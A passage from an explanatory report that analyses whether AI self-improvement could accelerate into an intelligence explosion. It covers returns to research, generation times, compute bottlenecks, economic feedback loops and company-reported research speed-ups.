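Progress can still accelerate despite all of this, because the models already assume that ideas get harder to find. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software raises the research labour needed to keep up the same percentage rate of progress by 78 per cent, but it raises the labour available by 100 per cent. Over ten doublings, the labour needed rises about 320-fold and the labour available 1,024-fold. With *r* = 0.8, the labour needed rises about 5,800-fold while the labour available still rises 1,024-fold, so progress slows. Compounding makes the difficulty very large in both cases, as Thorstad says, but the workforce also becomes very large, and progress accelerates if the labour available grows faster than the labour needed.

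One of his main examples even supports the opposite conclusion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. But that fall was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling required only about 15 per cent more research effort than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. It stayed steady because faster chips did not do the research themselves. Eth and Davidson put the historical *r* for computing hardware at about 7, though they suspect the estimate is somewhat too high.

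According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, standard growth models in which ideas get harder to find still generally produce explosive growth once the economy can use its output to make more labour. This is because any number of workers can use the same idea at once, so doubling both workers and ideas more than doubles output. Human labour does not grow this way, because richer countries do not automatically have more people, but the number of copies of an AI system could.

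Thorstad's argument about hardware is weaker. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. However, the survey measured chess and Go by Elo rating, and a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. The derivation of *p* assumes only that twice as many AI researchers can run on the same hardware when the software becomes twice as efficient, not that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power.

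His objection about bottlenecks is stronger. By Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. The simple equation leaves this out because it assumes that AI does all the research and that only labour is scarce.

### How far an acceleration could go

Thorstad's strongest point is that growth has to be sustained. He disputes the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but he allows that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. For AI to improve by orders of magnitude, the returns would have to stay above 1 throughout, and a period of fast growth does not guarantee that.

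His opponents agree that *r* must eventually drop below 1. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the physical limits of computation, and write that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They argue that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible.

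Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models software progress as having a ceiling. Each doubling of software lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. Progress stops accelerating earlier, when *r* falls below 1. This happens after one-sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling if *r* starts at 1.2, and after two-thirds of them if it starts at 3.

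Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after full automation, or 20 to 53 doublings. If *r* starts at 1.2, progress would speed up only until the software was between 10 and about 460 times more efficient, and then slow down. This assumes that *r* falls in a straight line, which could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. But if returns do decline in roughly this way, a process that starts slightly above the threshold will drop below it, and its long-run outcome will be much the same as if it had started slightly below. For progress to accelerate over many orders of magnitude, *r* would have to start well above 1 or the limit on efficiency would have to be very distant.

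## How do delays and bottlenecks change the self-improvement threshold?

In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*p*, every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers improve AI in rounds. They test an idea, build it into a new model and check the result before that model can help with the next idea. These delays limit how fast AI capability can grow through self-improvement, and a shortage of computing power for experiments can prevent that growth from accelerating at all.

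### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

In August 2026 Ord worked out how growth changes when self-improvement happens in rounds. Suppose each round takes two years and adds the square of the present capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after ten years, about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than exponential because the percentage gain increases every round. But capability remains finite, since ten years allow only five rounds and each adds a finite amount. If the same rule worked continuously, capability would become infinite after two years.

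A curve can reach infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote) only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. Solomonoff's doublings do this, taking two years, one year, half a year and so on, for a total of four years. If round number *n* takes 1/*n* years instead, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but the total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is about 101 years and an asymptote is possible.

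Ord's singularity theorem has only one other condition, that capability must eventually pass every level as the rounds continue. The gains can even shrink, from one unit to half a unit to a third and so on, and still meet this condition. But huge gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In the continuous equation, the asymptote seems to come from the growing size of the gains, but with rounds it depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds get shorter.

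Doubling time, which forecasters usually report, does not show whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter. Suppose every round takes six months, and capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third. The doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, yet capability stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

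### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to develop, and a successor to the technology that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but each probably has some minimum.

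The next table shows what a minimum does to Solomonoff's example. Capability starts at 1 and doubles in every round.

| Years | Rounds halve without limit | Rounds halve to a minimum of three months | Rounds always take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 4 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | – | about 540 million | 32 |

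For the first 45 months, nobody could tell the first two processes apart by measuring capability. After that, the process with a minimum grows exponentially, doubling every three months. Its capability never reaches infinity, but it grows much faster than a plan based on doubling every two years would assume.

Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed, and eventually levels off near some ceiling. Growth at machine speed is exponential only if each round raises capability by about the same percentage. If each round added the same absolute amount instead, capability would rise in a straight line.

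On this view, self-improvement accelerates only during the change from human to machine speed, and its effect depends on the size of that change. A tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-speed progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

Whether progress looks exponential or linear depends on the scale used to measure capability, but many changes of scale leave the condition for an asymptote unchanged. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. More generally, if two measures always go to infinity together, either both have an asymptote at the same date or neither has one. The result can differ if one measure has a maximum, as a success rate does at 100 per cent. Researchers can measure the generation time in months, without a scale of capability.

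The condition concerns the whole future course of the process. Slow growth now could speed up later, and fast growth could slow down, so measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out a future asymptote. Ord treats a measured growth exponent above 1 as some evidence for explosive growth, but not as a conclusive test.

### A reproduction number for improvements

A process without an asymptote can still have a threshold at which small gains begin to build on each other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

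reproduction number = possible feedback × share that survives / rate at which progress gets harder.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in AI research ability could make later research 1.5 per cent more productive. Some of the AI's ideas fail in testing or never make it into the next model, so only 60 per cent of that benefit survives, leaving a 0.9 per cent improvement. The gain has also used up some of the easier ideas, which makes further progress 0.75 per cent harder. Dividing 0.9 by 0.75 gives a reproduction number of 1.2, so small gains grow from one round to the next. If only 40 per cent of the benefit survived, the number would be 0.8 and the gains would fade. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware and none of the benefit is lost, the reproduction number equals the returns to research, *r*.

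Whether a model is above this critical point depends on the company using it as well as on the model's intelligence. The same model could be above it in a company that tests and adopts good ideas efficiently, and below it in one where most good ideas don't get through review. A company can be above it even if people still do much of the work.

More computing power or more staff can speed up progress without pushing it past the threshold. They bring gains sooner but also use up the easy ideas sooner, so both sides of the ratio change by the same factor. Progress can therefore be fast below the threshold and slow above it. Extra computing power raises the reproduction number if it changes one of the three parts, for example by letting the company test ideas it would otherwise have dropped.

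Delay limits how fast gains can amplify. If an improvement takes six months to feed back into better research, a reproduction number of 1.2 can multiply a gain by at most 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 in a year. This is a continuously compounded rate of ln 1.2/0.5, or about 36 per cent a year. The limit applies to the extra capability that grows out of one small gain. Total capability may rise faster for other reasons.

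Most processes would stay below the limit. If research gets harder at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, Burtsev's equation gives an amplification rate of about 13 per cent a year for the same reproduction number and delay. Doubling the pace of all research raises this rate to 19 per cent, and a tenfold increase raises it to 30 per cent, but no increase in pace can raise it above 36 per cent. Shortening the delay to three months would double that limit.

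Several companies can also cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A regulator who checked each company separately would find both below the threshold and miss that the industry was accelerating.

### How amplification ends

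In Burtsev's main example, the difficulty of research grows without bound as capability approaches the limit of current methods. The reproduction number must therefore eventually fall below 1, however strong the feedback was at first. Burtsev simulates this with different strengths of feedback and records when capability gets half and four-fifths of the way to the limit.

| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to halfway | Years to four-fifths |
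|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the strengths for illustration and took the 24 years in the top row from surveys of experts in 2023 and 2025, so the times are not forecasts and only the differences between rows matter. Feedback has a large effect both below and above the threshold of 1. In the second row, the process never comes near the threshold, but feedback still brings the four-fifths mark forward by 22 years. In the third, the process rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again before halfway, but the time it saved is not lost afterwards.

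A new kind of AI could raise the limit and start another period of amplification. Ord lists several possible limits. The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best neural network may use its computing power far less well than is possible. AI systems may lack data on skills that nobody has written down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic events far ahead. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence, and where it stops could depend on where it started.

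### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers debate one bottleneck more than any other, the computing power needed for experiments. AI developers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, so even a million automated researchers could not test many of their ideas without spare chips. Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and then tries to answer it.

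The answer depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, the measure that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links in the economy. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, the formula gives the following speeds for software progress, compared with a starting speed of 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times more thinking | A million times more | Unlimited thinking |
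|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Epoch AI, which made the objection, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At about that value, even unlimited thinking would make progress less than six times faster, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. Epoch AI concluded that self-improvement in software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

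Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply well to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas the ratio of thinking to computing power could rise a millionfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, and their median guess was six times.

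Davidson also finds the implied top speeds too low to believe. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale, stop the failures early and speed up every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few such options. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In the table, the exact value within that range matters little at first. A thousandfold increase in thinking gives a speed of between 10 and 32, but a millionfold increase gives a speed of between 24 and 1,000.

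He also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so total research input doubles whatever the elasticity. A fixed stock of chips would then not be the kind of bottleneck the objection describes.

This works only if small or old-fashioned experiments remain useful. If researchers can learn only from models nearly as large as the newest one, better software does not help, because developers use the savings to train more ambitious models and each experiment grows as well. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of computing power. If these experiments had been the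 bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. However, the number of human researchers grew over the same period, so this is weaker evidence about research with fixed resources than it seems.

Davidson relies most on the argument that there are many routes to better AI, some of which need no large experiments. For example, developers might learn enough from small tests or make substantial progress by improving the scaffolding around a model. The objection holds only if a shortage of computing power blocks every route.

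Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes.

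In the first model, each 1 per cent rise in salaries relative to the price of computing power went with 2.58 per cent more research computing per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. The second model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and so adjusts for the growing size of the newest AI models. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. In the second model, the companies' use of computing power grew because their AI models got larger, not because computing power got cheaper.

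The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. At 2.58, software could improve explosively on fixed hardware if the returns to research are high enough. At any value below 1, with the number of experiments fixed, it could do so only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

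The second model seems to describe the companies' choices better, because the size of their newest models should not have changed the result so much if the first were right. But its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had data only on what OpenAI spent on research computing in one year, which was a third of what it spent on training. They applied this ratio to every company and year, so they assumed the number of near-frontier experiments rather than measuring it. The second model is supposed to measure the effect of that number, so its estimate of −0.10 deserves little weight.

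Later work has not settled the matter. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that no single elasticity could settle it, because an elasticity describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive over time. Whitfill has suggested that the elasticity could also fall during an explosion, which would then fizzle out once the value dropped below 1. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) considers shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models. It does not find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

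Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone would bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, a combined measure of hardware and software, in less than a year, though he called the numbers very tentative. So even a leading defender of the possibility thought the bottleneck would probably prevent an explosion of that size.

### Does friction wear the loop down?

In March 2026, Lambert argued that many kinds of friction, not just one missing input, would hold back self-improvement, and that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

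His first reason is that AI can most easily automate research with a single clear score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score may not make a model more useful to its users. A leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, over software that searched automatically for better model designs, but the software never changed his job.

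He also expects diminishing returns from running many AI agents at once. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars, and Lambert doubts they would give it all to an AI system to experiment with on its own. He considers this friction the smallest.

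A process can run away even when part of each gain is lost. In Burtsev's terms, friction lowers the share of each gain that survives. If half of every gain is lost, the reproduction number is still above 1 when the possible feedback is more than twice as strong as the growing difficulty. Lambert is right only if the possible feedback is weak or the losses increase as AI does more of the work. He argues that the losses do increase, because more agents and computing power bring more loss and repetition.

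One of Lambert's readers asked whether this friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". A person who cannot direct 300 agents could ask another AI system to do it. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same difficulty soon, but gives no evidence for a fixed limit. Another reader replied that better models would produce better training data for their successors, which would reduce the friction.

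Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, treats the problem of too many agents as something researchers could measure. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there are already. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's output in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Only so many researchers can do useful work at once, though better tools for dividing and combining their work can raise that limit.

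The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only keep pace with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. This case resembles Ord's exponential at machine speed.

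Trammell says that new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly, which could greatly increase the number that can work together. But the copies also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone does this, Lambert's friction is a reasonable guess about present systems, but we don't know whether it will limit later ones.

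Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress is also hard to test because he does not specify a scale. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in nearly straight lines while their time horizons have grown exponentially, so the same progress could match his forecast on the index but not on time horizons.

### Feedback through the wider economy

A software loop that hits a shortage of chips can continue if AI also helps to make chips or earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others; for example, better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers, which raise output further. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes the increasing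 difficulty of finding ideas. The whole system can therefore be above its threshold while the software loop is still below its own.

In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because the returns to research have fallen much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. Long-run growth rises smoothly but increasingly steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector doubles long-run growth, and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive.

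In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Ord's argument implies that no real process could follow it to the end, because building chip factories and power stations takes time. The result is best read as evidence that the different kinds of feedback strongly reinforce each other, not as a prediction of when this will happen.

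Davidson and colleagues also warn that output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*p*, *A* reaches infinity after 1/(*g* × (*p* − 1)) years, where *g* is the starting annual growth rate. With *p* = 1.1, an economy that starts out growing by 2 per cent a year would take 500 years to get there. After the first 50 years it would be growing by about 2.2 per cent a year, compared with about 1.8 per cent for an economy that started at the same rate with *p* = 0.9. Economists could easily mistake that difference for ordinary variation, even though one economy is on a path to explosive growth and the other is slowing down.

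With the same *p* of 1.1, a process that starts at 100 per cent a year takes only ten years. A process just above the threshold therefore grows slowly for decades only if it starts slowly, which is true of the world economy but not of AI software.

Feedback through the economy also takes longer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the loops beyond algorithms could take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for a rapid explosion in software, but it considers the case for some acceleration more robust than most people realise. Under Burtsev's limit, gains that take five years to return through new factories and power stations can grow by no more than about 15 per cent a year, even with a reproduction number of 2. A software loop with a reproduction number of only 1.2 but a delay of six months could grow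 by up to 44 per cent a year.

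## Is AI research near the self-improvement threshold now?

Leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models speed up the companies' research, and the gains look large. It is harder to measure how close self-improvement is to its threshold, because that depends on the balance between two effects. A better model makes later research more productive, but the discoveries it helps to make use up the easier ideas. At the threshold, these two effects are equal.

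### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Claude Mythos Preview relative to their output without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much.

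Anthropic also tests each new model on how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns that all three figures are easy to misread. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. The speed-test result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so it does not mean Anthropic can train real models 52 times faster.

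Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked the models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

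OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in during more than half of the successful attempts.

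### Why a large speed-up can go with weak feedback

Suppose each of company A's last three models made its researchers four times as productive as they would be without AI. At company B, the previous model made researchers 20 per cent more productive than they would be without AI, and the new one makes them 50 per cent more productive. Company A gains far more from AI, but its last two models did not speed up research any further. Company B's new model raised research productivity by 25 per cent over the previous one, so the feedback there is much stronger.

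Anthropic's survey compares working with AI to working without it, so it measures the speed-up from using AI, not how much each better model adds. OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring that because they compare two dates. If people do whatever the agents fail to do, and checking takes no time, people's share of the work fell from 77 to 54 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that makes the work 43 per cent faster. But the figures cover only two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Those tasks may be easier than the ones people kept, and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

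More output helps the next model only if the later stages of development can use it. As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, reviewing it became a bottleneck. In one experiment, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own results and those of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

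eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point about OpenAI's count of the workdays' worth of tasks that it gives to agents. The count shows how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More generally, an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out.

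### Three elasticities and a threshold of 15 per cent

To estimate the feedback itself, Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research improves the software. Progress keeps accelerating, with staff and computing power held fixed, if

returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1.

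The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Software efficiency rises when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an *r* of about 1.

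To estimate how capability responds to software efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much to the index as doubling training compute, about 4.5 points. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points, which is a response of 6.5 in the formula's units.

The remaining factor is how much one extra point raises research productivity. This gain must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be above the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive. The choice of scale does not affect the result. If Epoch AI made its points half as large, the response of capability would double to 13 and the required gain per point would halve.

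Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent for each point of model score. They take the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's survey and assume that AI gave little or no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and 16 successive gains of 9 per cent multiply productivity by about four.

At that rate, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency makes research about 0.56 per cent more productive. Research needs to become 1 per cent more productive to keep up the same percentage rate of progress, so the feedback has a little over half the strength needed. By the formula 1/(1 − *k*), feedback of 0.56 would still eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, given the same growth in staff and computing power.

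### How firm is the estimate?

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the fourfold speed-up is an overestimate, and a twofold one would imply a gain of only about 4 per cent per point. People's work is also only part of research, so total research productivity rises by less than the researchers' own productivity. The staff in the survey were also using Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to Opus 4.8.

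However, an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI raised productivity to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, and then to 4 times that original level over the last six. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but it would have been about 4 per cent per point in the first stretch and 18 per cent in the second, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing, so their estimate is better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026.

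The 15 per cent is uncertain too. This table shows how it changes with the published estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, if research inputs triple each year and the response of capability is 6.5:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
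| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The two lowest figures cover only initial training, the first on small models and the second on leading ones. The highest covers the whole development process. At the highest figure, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Other choices raise the threshold. The three Llama model families that Epoch AI studied imply a response of capability of only about 4, which would raise the required gain to 25 per cent. The calculation also leaves out growth in the computing power that companies use to run AI agents for research. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If total research inputs more than tripled in a year, the returns to research were below 1. But the company is unlikely to have made this change unless the agents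 had become much more useful.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. It suggests that feedback was probably below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

### Narrow acceleration

Even a strong self-improvement loop might speed up only some kinds of progress. It needs AI that is good at improving AI software, but that AI doesn't have to be good at law, management or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI learns fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

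Suppose software efficiency grows by 10 per cent in one year, 20 per cent in the next and 40 per cent in the third. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises broader abilities by 1 per cent in the first year, 0.5 per cent in the second and 0.25 per cent in the third, they grow by a steady 10 per cent a year. Someone inside an AI company would see the growth rate of efficiency double each year, while most of its customers would see ordinary progress. Broader abilities might suddenly catch up if the narrow system discovered a method that let models learn new subjects from very little data.

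### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also run out because AI improves only part of the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times more efficient. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, training would be only 2 times more efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

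Progress would then come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. It would accelerate while AI worked through improvements that are easy to find and check, then slow down when the parts AI couldn't yet improve became the bottleneck. Another spurt could begin if AI learned to improve those parts.

METR found experimental evidence for this pattern when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with NanoGPT contributors, it estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made hardly any more once they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. This suggests that Anthropic's 52-fold result reflects a stage when easy improvements are still available. The result does not show that agents could keep improving software that experts have already spent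 years optimising.

The supply of training compute could also limit self-improvement. Some software improvements help only very large models, so on fixed hardware their benefit would stop growing. But researchers may have found these improvements because they expected computing power to keep growing. With fixed hardware, they or their AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs.

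### Better AI and cheaper AI

Tadepalli argues that a single measure of research ability obscures two separate requirements for self-improvement. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough for self-improvement to keep accelerating on fixed hardware with a fixed number of people.

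Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. If its AI becomes ten times more efficient, the same chips can run 10,000. With Tadepalli's formula and his main assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, the company's total research output, measured in human researchers, is as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 AI researchers | 10,000 AI researchers |
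|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 550 |
| 90% | 1,100 | 6,800 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, running ten times as many AI researchers raises output by less than 30 per cent, because people still have to do the other half. But with 1,000 AI researchers, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent does not raise output, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

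The two conditions are

efficiency returns = *g*ₑ / *g*ᵣ > 1

capability returns = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*ᵣ) > 1.

The letter *g* stands for continuously compounded growth per year, so a value of 0.69 means doubling every year. Tadepalli uses these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*ₑ | Growth in AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
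| *g*ᵣ | Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| *g*ₕ | Growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| *s* | Share of that growth due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| *k* | How quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| *σ* | How easily research tasks replace one another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency condition compares the growth rate of AI efficiency with that of the number of researchers. AI becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it.

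The capability condition depends on an estimate of how fast the work that only people can do is shrinking. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. With *k* = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. About half of the growth in horizons comes from better software, and only that half counts when hardware is fixed. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold.

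This part of the model is probably too optimistic about the very long run. In METR's repeated attempts, models fail consistently at some tasks within their horizon, so task length is not the only obstacle. If AI could never do 5 per cent of research work, however long its horizon became, the capability condition would eventually fail. But research output could first rise to about 2,200 times what the human staff could produce alone if *σ* = 0.61, or 20 times if tasks could not replace one another at all.

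### What the 49 per cent means

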